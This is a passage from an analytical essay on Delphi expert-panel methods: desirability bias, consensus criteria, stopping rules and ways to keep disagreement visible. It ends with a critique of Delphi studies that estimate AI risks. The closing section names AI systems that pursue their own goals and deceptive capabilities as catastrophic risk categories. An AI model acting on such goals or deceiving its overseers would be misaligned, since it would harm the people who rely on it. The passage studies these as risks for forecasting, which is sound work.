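Comparing different items with one another is much less informative. Beiderbeck (2023) describes a real-time Delphi study in which 110 experts judged how the COVID-19 pandemic would affect European football. They estimated the probabilities of seven developments by 2022. Across the seven, average probability and average desirability were almost uncorrelated (about −0.04), but this doesn't rule out bias. The least wanted development, the bankruptcy of at least one in ten lower-league clubs, had the highest probability, at 66 percent. The experts answered in April and May 2020, when clubs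 faced the loss of their income from matches, so bankruptcies looked likely even to experts who didn't want them. Their wishes may still have lowered their estimates, since an expert who said 60 percent might have said 75 if he had not cared about the clubs.

Comparing panelists' answers to one item at a time also controls for most of the real effect that wishes have on what gets built. Governments want driverless buses to the same extent whichever panelist is answering, so the governments' wishes can't explain why F gives a higher probability than A. The two exceptions are that a panelist may control the money, or may assume that everyone else shares her wishes and therefore expect more political support than exists. A commenter on the foresight blog Andy Hinesight, apparently Philipp Ecken, who led the main study of this bias, points out that participants in that study had no personal control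 over the events they forecast, which rules out the first exception but not the second.

### Why a correlation does not show the cause

Even on a single item, the correlation doesn't show that wishes changed the estimates. Expectations may instead have shaped wishes, if people who are convinced that driverless buses are coming take jobs in the industry and grow to like them. Or one belief may affect both ratings. F may expect the buses to be cheap and safe, which is a good reason both to want them and to think cities will buy them. A may be picturing an unreliable bus that nobody would want or buy.

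Mood could have a similar effect. The organisers of the football study asked participants how optimistic they were and how often they had recently felt happy, angry, afraid or sad. *The impact of COVID-19 on the European football ecosystem* reports that these feelings affected their ratings. A cheerful expert might rate an event as both more pleasant and more likely, without either judgment causing the other.

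Researchers could test whether wishes influence estimates, rather than the other way around, by promising a randomly chosen half of the participants a bonus if some event happens within the next few months, then comparing the two halves' estimates. Since chance would decide who was promised the bonus, a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the wish. Psychologists have found less evidence than one might expect that wanting an outcome alone makes people more optimistic about it, and it may sometimes make them more pessimistic.

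### The evidence from Delphi studies

In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed data from six Delphi studies. Participants systematically gave higher probabilities to desirable projections (statements about the future) than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not necessarily disappear. Using six studies makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual panel or topic. It is still a pattern in survey answers, though, and the problem of cause and effect applies.

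Ecken and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate, after a study ends, how much desirability affected its results. They intended organisers to report this estimate alongside the usual figures. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, a guide that grew out of the football study, describes the procedure as adjusting the probabilities based on the experts' desirability ratings.

A simple adjustment of this general kind has four steps. The analyst first arranges the data with one row for each panelist's answers on each item. For each item, the analyst then estimates β, the number of percentage points by which probability rises with each point of desirability. The third step is to adjust every answer to what the panelist would supposedly have said if neutral:

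adjusted probability = p − β(d − 3)

where p is the panelist's probability, d is the desirability rating and 3 is the neutral point of the scale. Finally, the analyst averages the adjusted answers and compares the result with the original average. For the bus panel β is 10, so the adjustment raises A's answer from 35 to 45 percent and lowers E's from 80 to 60. The panel's mean falls from 60 to 50 percent.

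The figure of 50 percent is right only if bias explains the whole relationship between desirability and probability. If half of it comes from F's sound reasons for thinking the buses will be cheap, β should be 5 and the mean should fall only to 55 percent. The adjustment also fails when everyone has the same wish. If all six panelists had rated the buses' desirability 5, β could not be estimated because the ratings would not differ, yet the panel's average might be least accurate in this case.

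The guide reports that the procedure of Ecken and colleagues took a lot of work, and it recommends simpler checks, such as an ordinary correlation. A correlation may reveal a problem but doesn't show a planner how many percentage points to take off an estimate. Some organisers can't run even this check because they don't ask panelists about desirability. *A look into the future of blockchain technology* explains that its organisers left the question out to shorten the questionnaire and lose fewer panelists. Their concern was reasonable, since 28 of the 50 experts they invited completed the second round.

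A large European study seems to contradict Ecken and colleagues. Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, analysed a survey that helped the European Union plan its research funding. Participants estimated when developments would happen and chose arguments to support their answers, and could see how often others had chosen each one. They did not estimate earlier dates for developments that had more votes for arguments calling them desirable. The researchers called the absence of a consistent desirability bias surprising but encouraging.

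This is weaker evidence against the bias than it looks, because it comes from comparing different developments. Some of the things people want most, such as a cure for dementia, are also very hard to achieve. Without wishful thinking, the experts might have expected the desirable developments later than the others, rather than at about the same time. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports that a European panel considered desirable AI policies less probable, but the panel could still have been too hopeful about them. Unlike the usual design, the survey that Cuhls and colleagues analysed also showed participants one another's arguments, which may have reduced the bias.

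### Why feedback may not remove it

Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, distinguish biases that affect panelists' first estimates from those that affect their revisions. They put desirability bias in the first group. The second group contains the bandwagon effect (conformity) and belief perseverance (keeping a belief despite evidence against it). Together, these biases could preserve the effect of a shared wish on the estimates through every round.

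Suppose an unbiased judge would give a technology a 40 percent chance. Seven panelists want it and say 60, while three have no preference and say 40. The median is 60 and the mean is 54. If everyone then moves halfway to the median, the three neutral panelists say 50 and the mean rises to 57. The organisers may also have asked the neutral panelists to justify their unusual answers, although only their first estimates were unbiased.

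The decline that Ecken and colleagues observed over the rounds therefore does not necessarily mean that feedback made the panel's forecast less biased. If all six members of the bus panel move halfway to their mean of 60 percent, the differences between them halve and β falls from 10 to 5, but the mean is still 60. The adjustment would now lower it only to 55 instead of 50. Analysts should therefore estimate the bias from first-round answers, before feedback has drawn the panelists together. The correlation would still be 0.83 after this revision, because every answer moves the same proportion of the way to the mean, so a correlation and an estimate of β can lead to different conclusions about what feedback did.

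Panelists who see each other's reasons may at least notice some wishes. The drug-development article advises facilitators to listen to the experts' language, ask for the scientific grounds of their beliefs, and challenge them if they seem to be expressing a hope. A Delphi panel can do some of this in writing. If a panelist's rationale for an early date is that patients urgently need the treatment, others can point out that the need doesn't make the treatment easier to develop. But few people give a wish as their reason. They are more likely to remember three promising trials and forget four that failed, and only a panelist who knows about the failed trials can correct them.

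The football study's organisers tried to prevent the bias by explaining common biases to participants and providing separate boxes for arguments for and against each development, so that people would think about both. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to avoid emotive wording. For example, "Driverless buses will free city streets from dangerous drivers" presents the development as desirable before panelists have estimated its probability.

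### Opposed wishes on a mixed panel

If some panelists want an event and others fear it, their errors may cancel out. Suppose again that the unbiased answer is 40 percent, and that supporters of a technology say 60 and opponents say 20. The results depend on how many there are of each:

| Supporters | Opponents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 3 | 48 | 60 |
| 3 | 7 | 32 | 20 |

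With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, their errors cancel out. With seven supporters, the mean is eight points too high and the median is 20 points too high, because the median is the supporters' answer. The median's resistance to extreme answers is normally an advantage, but here it removes the influence of the opponents, whose errors would have offset some of the supporters'.

Having equal numbers of supporters and opponents doesn't remove the bias if one side's feelings affect its estimates more. If five supporters say 60 and five opponents subtract only five points from 40 and say 35, the panel's mean is 47.5. The organisers also can't tell from a mean of 40 whether two opposite errors have cancelled. The supporters may have been right to say 60 because they knew the technology better, in which case averaging their answers with those of fearful opponents made the forecast worse.

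Panelists from different disciplines may still want the same outcome. An engineer, an economist and a lawyer may all have joined a panel on driverless buses because they work for companies that hope to sell them. A panel's average rating can also be neutral even though individual members want or fear a development. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, a Delphi study of working life, the average desirability of the scenarios was −0.04, where 0 was neutral, but the experts' ratings varied considerably. Organisers should therefore report how many people in each discipline want or fear each development, along with the two groups' estimates. The guide from the football study recommends at least 15 to 20 experts in each subgroup to test such differences statistically, which is more than many panels have in total.

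### Dread and the estimates of people who study AI harms

Desirability bias, as usually defined, makes people underestimate the chances of outcomes they fear. Critics of panels on AI harms are more likely to worry about the opposite, that people who dread a catastrophe will overestimate its chances. Someone who spends every working day thinking about how AI could cause a disaster will find such scenarios easy to imagine, and may therefore judge them more likely than they are. They may also think it worse to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm, and choose the higher figure when unsure. But dread might also lead people to avoid thinking about a danger, so nobody can assume which way it shifts a panel's estimates.

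Recruitment could produce high estimates even if dread has no effect on anyone's judgment. People who think a catastrophe is likely have more reason to work on preventing it and to answer a questionnaire about it, so self-selection is a concern for AI risk panels. The biostasis survey may instead have selected for optimists, because its organisers found respondents through the speakers at a biostasis conference and their professional networks, and people who think revival is impossible seldom speak at such conferences.

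The correction for desirability is little help here. Nearly everyone would give human extinction the lowest desirability rating, so there would be too little variation to estimate β. Asking panelists how worried they are would produce more varied answers, but their worry may result from their probability estimates, since someone who sees a 30 percent chance of catastrophe has good reason to worry more than someone who sees a 1 percent chance.

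Some high estimates may reflect the order of the questions rather than concern or knowledge. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts gave probabilities for benchmark tasks arranged in order of increasing difficulty, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise the probability with each new task. Only seven experts gave estimates for all the tasks, and the organisers removed data from two who had misunderstood the question, so a few people's habits could have affected the result considerably. Presenting the tasks in random order, as in the football study, would prevent this drift from consistently favouring the harder ones.

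Several tests could help to show whether concern or knowledge raises the estimates of people who work on AI harms:

| Test | Likely result if concern raises estimates | Likely result if knowledge raises estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Score their near-term forecasts | Too high for harmful events, but not for neutral ones | Accurate for both |
| Compare people who do equally well on a test of relevant facts | The more concerned still give higher probabilities | Little difference |
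| Give the same evidence to well-informed people who are less concerned | Their estimates hardly change | Their estimates rise |
| Describe the same event in neutral or alarming words | Alarming words raise the estimates | The wording makes little difference |

The wording test would be the easiest to run. Organisers could ask a randomly chosen half of the panel how likely it is that an AI system will find and exploit a certain type of software flaw by a given date. The other half would see the same question with an added sentence about how criminals could use this ability to shut down a hospital. Both halves would be forecasting the same event, so any difference between their estimates would be due to the added sentence or to chance. The test would not detect the effect of dread on panellists who always have such attacks in mind, because they would think of them with or without the sentence.

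Scoring forecasts against what happened would reveal this effect. If concerned experts predicted far more AI-related security breaches than occurred, but were accurate about benchmark scores and company revenues, their concern would be a likely explanation. It would be more likely still if less concerned experts with similar knowledge did not make the same error. Several years of such forecasts would be useful evidence about near-term harms, but much weaker evidence about the probability of extinction.

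## How consensus is measured and when rounds stop

Panelists may agree merely because they want the same thing. Organisers can also report agreement that doesn't exist, because many summary statistics look much the same for united and divided panels. Reported agreement depends partly on when organisers end the rounds and on their consensus criterion, the rule they use to decide whether the panel agrees.

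### Five criteria and what they miss

Suppose 20 panelists rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten answer 2 and ten answer 4, so half the panel rejects the statement and half accepts it. The verdict depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Typical rule | Result for this panel | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement (share answering 4 or 5) | At least 75% | 50% | No |
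| Interquartile range | At most 1 | 2 | No |
| Coefficient of variation | At most 0.5 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Share within one point of the median | At least 90% | 100% | Yes |

Percentage agreement is the percentage of panelists who choose an answer that the organisers count as agreement. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, found that 81 percent of 287 studies used it. If 75 percent of a panel accept a statement, this measure doesn't show whether the others are undecided or strongly reject it. Some organisers therefore also limit the share who disagree, for example by requiring at least 70 percent to answer 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale and fewer than 15 percent to answer 1 or 2.

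Measured consensus also depends on the rating scale. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues, who applied a 75 percent cut-off to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the researchers had counted a different number of response options as agreement on each scale. A consensus percentage therefore means little unless readers know which options counted as agreement.

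The interquartile range, Q₃ − Q₁, also shows the split here, but it ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. If 16 panelists answer 4 and the other four answer 1, the range is zero, the best possible score, even if those four are all the lawyers on the panel.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In a 1976 Delphi study of air travel, English and Kernan treated a value of 0.5 or less as good agreement. But the coefficient depends on where the scale starts. If half a panel expects a technology in 2030 and half in 2060, the standard deviation is about 15 years and the mean is 2045, so the coefficient is about 0.007 and the split panel easily meets the threshold. Counted in years from 2026, the same answers are 4 and 34, the mean is 19 and the coefficient is about 0.8, which is above the threshold. The coefficient is therefore unsuitable for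 calendar dates and for rating scales whose lowest number is arbitrary.

The share of answers within one point of the median gives the most misleading result. The split panel's median is 3, halfway between its two middle answers, 2 and 4. Every answer is within one point of the median, so the panel passes a 90 percent rule even though nobody chose 3. On a five-point scale, the range from 2 to 4 covers three of the five possible answers, so random answers would fall inside it 60 percent of the time.

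The organisers can solve this by also requiring at least half the panel to choose the median itself. The split panel then fails, because nobody in it chose the median. A panel in which three people answer 2, 14 answer 3 and three answer 4 passes both tests, with 70 percent on the median. The organisers also need a rule for medians that fall between two points on the scale, such as taking the lower of the two middle answers. Without one, if ten people answer 3 and ten answer 4, the median is 3.5, which nobody could have chosen, and a panel in close agreement fails.

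The minimum share also has to be high enough to exclude divided panels. With a minimum of 20 percent, a panel that gave eight 2s, four 3s and eight 4s would pass, even though the median, 3, is the least common answer. Organisers who want a low minimum can also require that no other answer be more common than the median.

When panelists rank items instead of rating them, organisers often use Kendall's W. If m panelists rank n items, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that item i receives, then

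W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

where R̄ is the average of the sums. W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if all the sums are equal. Suppose ten engineers rank four research priorities 1, 2, 3, 4 and ten economists rank them 4, 3, 2, 1. Every item's ranks add up to 50, so W is 0, much as it would be if everyone had ranked at random. Kendall's W can't distinguish two firmly opposed camps from a panel with no shared views at all.

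With 15 engineers and five economists, W is 0.25. The usual significance test uses m(n − 1)W, here 15, and gives a probability of about 0.002 that random rankings would agree this closely. Because the test only shows that the rankings are unlikely to be random, an organiser could truthfully report "statistically significant agreement" even though a quarter of the panel had put the priorities in the opposite order.

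### Stability between rounds

Agreement describes the answers in one round, while stability describes how little they change from one round to the next. A panel can be stable without agreeing, or pass an agreement rule while its answers are still moving. Scheibe and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the class of transport planners, proposed measuring stability directly. They compared the bar charts from two successive rounds:

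change = 100% × ½ Σ|fⱼ − gⱼ| / n

where fⱼ and gⱼ are the numbers of panelists who gave answer j in the two rounds. The sum is halved because each person who moves lowers one bar and raises another. For one of the class's nine goals, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12, equivalent to six of the 21 participants changing their answers, or 28.6 percent. Between the second and third rounds they added up to four, equivalent to two participants, or 9.5 percent.

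The researchers counted changes below 15 percent as stable. They based this figure on the share of participants who moved off the most common rating, which they took as normal wavering, rather than on statistical theory. By the third round, eight of the nine goals were stable by this standard, three of them barely. On the ninth, the change had risen from 24 to 33 percent. The cut-off is coarse for a class of 21, because three changes make 14 percent and four make 19.

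The measure doesn't detect opposite moves that cancel out. If the ten engineers on a panel move from 2 to 4 while the ten economists move from 4 to 2, the measured change is zero even though everyone has changed sides. Scheibe and colleagues accepted this because they were interested in the group's opinion. It matters more on a mixed panel, because the reasons behind each position would have changed completely. Chaffin and Talley's *Individual Stability in Delphi Studies* (1980) recommends following each panelist's answers instead. If every panelist's answers are stable, the group's must be too, but the group's can also be stable when individual answers change.

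Dajani, Sincoff and Talley (1979), in *Stability and Agreement Criteria for the Termination of Delphi Studies*, put the test for stability before the test for agreement. The organisers check whether the answers have stabilised, and run another round if they haven't. Once the answers are stable, they classify the result as unanimity, a majority, two opposed camps, a largest group that falls short of a majority, or no pattern at all. The study can stop with any of these results, so disagreement alone is no reason to continue.

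Their order of tests is better than their test for stability, a chi-squared comparison of the answers from two rounds. Suppose the split panel goes from ten against ten to 14 against six. The test gives a probability of about 0.2, so the organisers would find no significant change and declare the panel stable. By Scheibe and colleagues' measure, the change is 20 percent, so the panel needs another round. With 20 people, a significance test misses quite large movements. The chi-squared test also assumes that the two sets of answers are independent, but the same people gave both. Scheibe and colleagues had rejected conventional tests of variance partly for this reason.

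A stable split is itself a result. Delphi answers usually converge, so Scheibe and colleagues thought that a distribution that doesn't converge deserves "special interest". If ten panelists still answer 2 and ten still answer 4 after reading one another's reasons, a decision-maker learns that informed people disagree and that more feedback of the same kind probably won't change this. The organisers should first check that both camps understood the question the same way. A split can also persist because the panelists never received any reasons, or because they are defending their employers' positions.

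### Why stopping at the first agreement favours agreement

Many organisers remove an item from the questionnaire as soon as it meets the consensus criterion, which saves the panel time. But the panel then rates only the failed items again, so the number of items counted as reaching consensus can never fall in later rounds.

Suppose each of 20 panelists has a 60 percent chance of approving an item each time they see it, and 15 approvals count as consensus.

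| Rule | Chance of declaring consensus |
|---|---|
| One round only | 13% |
| Up to three rounds, stopping at the first success | 33% |
| Up to three rounds, requiring two successes in a row | 3% |

The calculation assumes that panelists decide afresh in each round. Real panelists mostly repeat their earlier answers, so the differences would be smaller, but they would be in the same direction even if the feedback put no pressure on anyone.

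Feedback may also push panelists towards agreement. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which panelists were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when told that agreement was above 75 percent than when told it was lower. They also suggest that some experts may go along with the majority just to end the study.

Two panels that wrote reporting guidelines for Delphi studies set different rules for consensus and for when to stop voting. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, asked Delphi specialists which details a report should contain. They accepted an item if at least 75 percent rated it 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and the panel didn't vote on it again. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, required 80 percent agreement and at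 least two rounds of voting on every item.

In the ACCORD study, four items passed in the first round and then fell below the 80 percent threshold in the second. One was that authors should describe the part that patients and the public had played. Agreement on it was 87.5 percent in the first round, 73.1 percent in the second and 76 percent in the third. If the organisers had accepted items as soon as they passed, they would have recorded strong agreement and missed the doubts. Several panelists commented that the item was essential for some subjects and irrelevant for others, which explained the fall. The steering committee unanimously restored the item, knowing that the panel was divided and why.

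A fixed number of rounds avoids rewarding agreement, but it may end the study while answers are still changing. The best rule is probably to continue until answers are stable, up to a maximum announced beforehand. If the panel reaches the maximum first, the organisers can report the result as unsettled. They also need to repeat at least some of the items the panel has already agreed on in the next questionnaire, because they can't check whether an answer is stable if the panel gave it only once.

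### What organisers do in practice

Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. In 98 of them, the researchers claimed to assess consensus, but they defined it in only 72, and beforehand in 64. Percentage agreement was the most common definition, with a median threshold of 75 percent. In 86 studies, the researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus, though they had set a numerical threshold in advance in only 42 of these. Seventy studies stopped after a fixed number of rounds, and consensus affected the decision to stop in only 23.

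Von der Gracht's *Consensus Measurement in Delphi Studies* (2012) reviews measures ranging from simple percentages to significance tests and finds no common standard. Like Dajani and his co-authors, von der Gracht argues that organisers should show that answers have stabilised before they claim consensus.

Schifano and Niederberger reviewed health studies published between 2018 and 2021. The median threshold was again 75 percent, but thresholds ranged from 40 to 100 percent. Only 36 percent of the studies reported that the organisers had defined consensus in advance, and 61 percent didn't report when it was defined. Thirty percent stopped after a set number of rounds, 23 percent when they reached consensus and 9 percent when answers were stable. The reason for stopping was unclear in 46 percent.

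These figures probably make practice in the field look better than it is. The reviewers included only studies that defined consensus, and they had already excluded 194 of 490 because the report left unclear how the organisers judged consensus or whether the study was a Delphi. For the same reason, comparing the two reviews can't show whether practice has improved since 2009.

Organisers who define consensus after seeing the answers can choose a threshold that suits them. Suppose ten items receive 62, 66, 68, 71, 72, 73, 76, 78, 81 and 85 percent support in the first round. A threshold of 80 percent gives consensus on two items, 75 percent on four and 70 percent on seven. All three thresholds are common in health studies, so none would seem unusual in the final report.

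Even policy Delphi studies, which are meant to bring out opposing views, often use consensus thresholds. Vicente Oliva (2026), in *The art in policy Delphi practice*, found recommended thresholds ranging from 51 percent to 75 or 80 percent. Some researchers advise setting the threshold while designing the study, but she notes that it is often more convenient to set it after the first round. She also thinks that unstated ideas about what counts as a "credible" view tilt the results towards agreement.

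The choice of criterion matters more when panels are mixed. According to Schifano and Niederberger, these panels reach consensus on fewer points than panels with similar members, which gives organisers who want agreement a reason to invite similar people. About 90 percent of the panels in their review were mixed, but only 6 percent of the studies reported feedback that showed how particular groups had answered.

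### The reporting guidelines of 2024

ACCORD has 35 items and covers all formal consensus methods in health research. Authors have to define consensus and explain why they chose that definition. They also have to state whether the panel voted again on items that had already passed, list the items they changed or removed, and explain departures from the plan, including changes to the stopping rule. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide, suggests that researchers in the social and educational sciences may find the list useful too.

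DELPHISTAR, the 38-item guideline by Niederberger and colleagues, is specific to Delphi. Under it, authors also have to report how they defined consensus and why the study stopped. It goes further than ACCORD on disagreement, because authors have to explain how they handled dissent and whether they analysed groups separately or gave them feedback by group. They also have to report the results of every round, which would let readers see how far the answers moved.

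Neither guideline sets a threshold or requires a test of stability. ACCORD is explicitly a guide to reporting studies, not to running them. An organiser could satisfy its item on final results by giving a median and a range. For the panel of ten 2s and ten 4s, that would be "median 3, range 2 to 4", which most readers would take for moderate agreement.

The vote on DELPHISTAR also shows how much can depend on a threshold. In the last round, 42 of 56 panelists, exactly 75 percent, wanted authors to illustrate the process, for instance with a flow chart, and the item was included. An item asking authors to explain how they had dealt with refusals and dropouts fell one vote short, although dropouts, unlike a missing flow chart, can create the appearance of consensus. An item on making the data available received only 61 percent, so authors can comply without letting anyone check the data for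 an unreported split. Niederberger and colleagues suggest that a later version could list the near misses as "desirable".

It is too early to say whether the guidelines will change much. An older one, which Jünger and colleagues wrote for palliative care, did not fundamentally improve reporting, according to Niederberger and colleagues. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* concludes that it is not yet clear how widely researchers will adopt the two new ones. A useful check would compare studies published before and after 2024 in journals that require a guideline and in journals that don't.

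### Ways to keep disagreement visible

The simplest method is to publish the answers of each discipline separately. Suppose the split panel consists of ten engineers and ten economists:

| | Engineers answering 2 | Engineers answering 4 | Economists answering 2 | Economists answering 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second possibility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two panels of engineers and economists can have the same total variance in their answers but split in different ways. If the split follows the disciplines exactly, the organisers should look for an assumption that engineers make and economists don't. If discipline explains none of the split, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how people read the question. Organisers can measure this as the share of the total variance that lies between the disciplines' means, which is 100 percent in the first case and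 zero in the second.

Organisers can also apply the consensus criterion to each discipline. If 15 engineers accept a statement and five lawyers reject it, the panel as a whole meets a 75 percent rule. Applying the same rule within each discipline would show that none of the lawyers agreed. But each of the five lawyers accounts for 20 percentage points, so organisers should report the number of people as well as percentages.

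Showing panelists each group's answers lets them see what they are disagreeing about. It may also bring the groups closer together. In an experiment by Brookes and colleagues, cited by Schifano and Niederberger, the groups' answers came closer when people saw how other groups had answered than when they saw only their own group's answers. A later randomised study by MacLennan and colleagues did not confirm this.

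Sometimes organisers don't know in advance which groups will disagree, and they can test the answers for two peaks. One simple statistic is the bimodality coefficient

b = (γ² + 1) / κ

where γ is the skewness of the answers (how lopsided they are) and κ is the kurtosis (how much of the spread comes from extreme answers). A flat distribution scores 5/9, and analysts usually take a higher score as a sign of two peaks. The split panel scores 1, the maximum. But so does any panel that uses only two answers, including one in which 19 people answer 4 and one answers 5.

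Hartigan and Hartigan's *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985) describes a more careful test, which measures how far the answers are from the nearest distribution with a single peak. It suits dates and probabilities better than five-point ratings, where many people inevitably give the same answer. Neither test is reliable for very small panels, and a bar chart of all the answers is often more informative than either.

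A harder problem arises when panelists answer several related questions. Suppose 20 panelists form four camps of five, and each camp rejects a different one of four statements and accepts the other three. Every statement has the support of 15 people, or 75 percent, so an organiser using the usual threshold would announce consensus on all four, even though nobody on the panel accepts all four. Checking each statement's ratings for two peaks or a low median wouldn't reveal this.

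Petri Tapio's *Disaggregative Policy Delphi* (2003) deals with this by grouping people's whole sets of answers. Tapio asked experts which futures they thought probable and which they would prefer for economic growth, road traffic and its carbon dioxide emissions in Finland. He used cluster analysis to group similar sets of answers, then drew on the experts' arguments to turn each cluster into a scenario. Applied to the four camps, the method would produce four positions, each held by at least one person.

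The clusters may cut across disciplines, and reporting results separately for engineers and economists wouldn't show this. But the analyst must choose how to measure distance and how many clusters to form, and most clustering methods will divide the answers even when they are evenly spread. Organisers should therefore check that a different method produces similar groups, and that the people in each group give similar reasons.

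### What a claim that experts agree must report

Readers cannot judge a claim of agreement without knowing the exact question, the criterion for agreement and the date the organisers chose that criterion. A Delphi panel's report should state these, along with why the rounds stopped and how much the answers changed between the last two. For panellists who answered both the first and last rounds, it should give the full distribution of answers in each round by discipline. It should also give the number who dropped out from each discipline, and present the main reasons of those who still disagree beside those of the majority.

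A Delphi report can describe a split between disciplines in a few sentences. For a panel of 20, it could replace "the experts reached consensus, with a median of 3" with "All ten engineers answered 2 and all ten economists answered 4 in both the second and third rounds. Nobody dropped out. The engineers expected the technology to fail its safety tests, and the economists expected it to pass."

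## Delphi studies of AI risks and capabilities

Few Delphi studies have examined AI. A 2025 review by Alon and colleagues, cited by Sarma and colleagues, covers 13 on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. By comparison, Schifano and Niederberger found 287 suitable studies in the health sciences over four years. Most expert forecasts of AI come from ordinary surveys, in which respondents don't see each other's answers.

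Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used Delphi to decide what AI forecasting researchers should study. They invited 32 people, mainly with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. The panelists answered four open questions, including which problems and methods deserved priority and which topics had been neglected. Four facilitators merged the suggestions and sent them back for comment. Twelve panelists then scored each suggestion from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Their priorities included checking forecasts that have only partly come due and making forecasts useful for decisions.

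This study began with the open round that most organisers now skip. But the panelists scored the topics only once, so the study can't show whether feedback would have changed their scores. The facilitators had also listed the topics by how much interest they thought the panel had shown in them, which may have encouraged high scores for those at the top.

### The severity scale

A much larger study followed between September and November 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The organisers, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, asked about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They took these from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier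 lists.

For each risk, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The scale covered ten kinds of harm. Two of them show how it worked:

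| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Catastrophic harm also included the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state. These thresholds are far from equivalent. Equating a million deaths with a $100 billion loss values each death at $100,000, roughly a hundredth of the value US government agencies use to assess safety rules. A $100 billion loss, labelled "economic collapse" on the scale, is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels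 may not match across kinds of harm.

The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test with six experts because some harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. They left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion does not fall into any severity level.

The panelists' comments suggest that this affected some answers. One panelist expected that, even with mitigations, it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. A loss of that size in one year falls into the gap, but over five years it adds up to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic. A panelist could therefore predict a catastrophe by expecting a familiar harm to continue.

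Another panelist asked whether to count all the harm AI does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them get transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that many of these patients' insurance would not cover. An economist would probably subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway, while a lawyer might hold the formula's makers responsible for all the deaths.

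### The probabilities of catastrophe

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Panelists claiming expertise | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual (%) | 95% confidence interval | With mitigations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
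| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5 | 16.9–26.4 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0 | 15.1–27.5 | 12 |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0 | 12.1–24.8 | 11 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6 | 12.0–21.6 | 7 |
| False information | 71 | 12.8 | 8.9–18.1 | 5–10 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

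The order of these risks means little, because their average severity scores all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale and the confidence intervals overlap. The interval for false information extends below 10 percent, so a different sample of similar experts might have produced a count other than 18. The intervals measure only how much the average might vary between such samples, and they would be just as narrow if all the panelists shared a large bias.

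The averages also don't show how the answers were distributed. If all 120 panelists who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. If three-quarters of them had said 6 percent and the rest 68 percent, the mean would be the same and the interval almost the same, but the median would be 6 percent. The real answers were surely more varied, but a spread this wide suggests that a minority with very high estimates raised the mean considerably. Reporting the median with each mean would have shown by how much.

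Adding the risks together would also be wrong. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if they were independent, but 10 percent if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

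With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). At most 34 panelists rated environmental harm. The probability fell by about ten points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, but the proportional fall was greater for competitive dynamics because it started lower. The panel may have thought races between developers were easier to restrain. But the organisers deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, so panelists may have imagined quite different policies.

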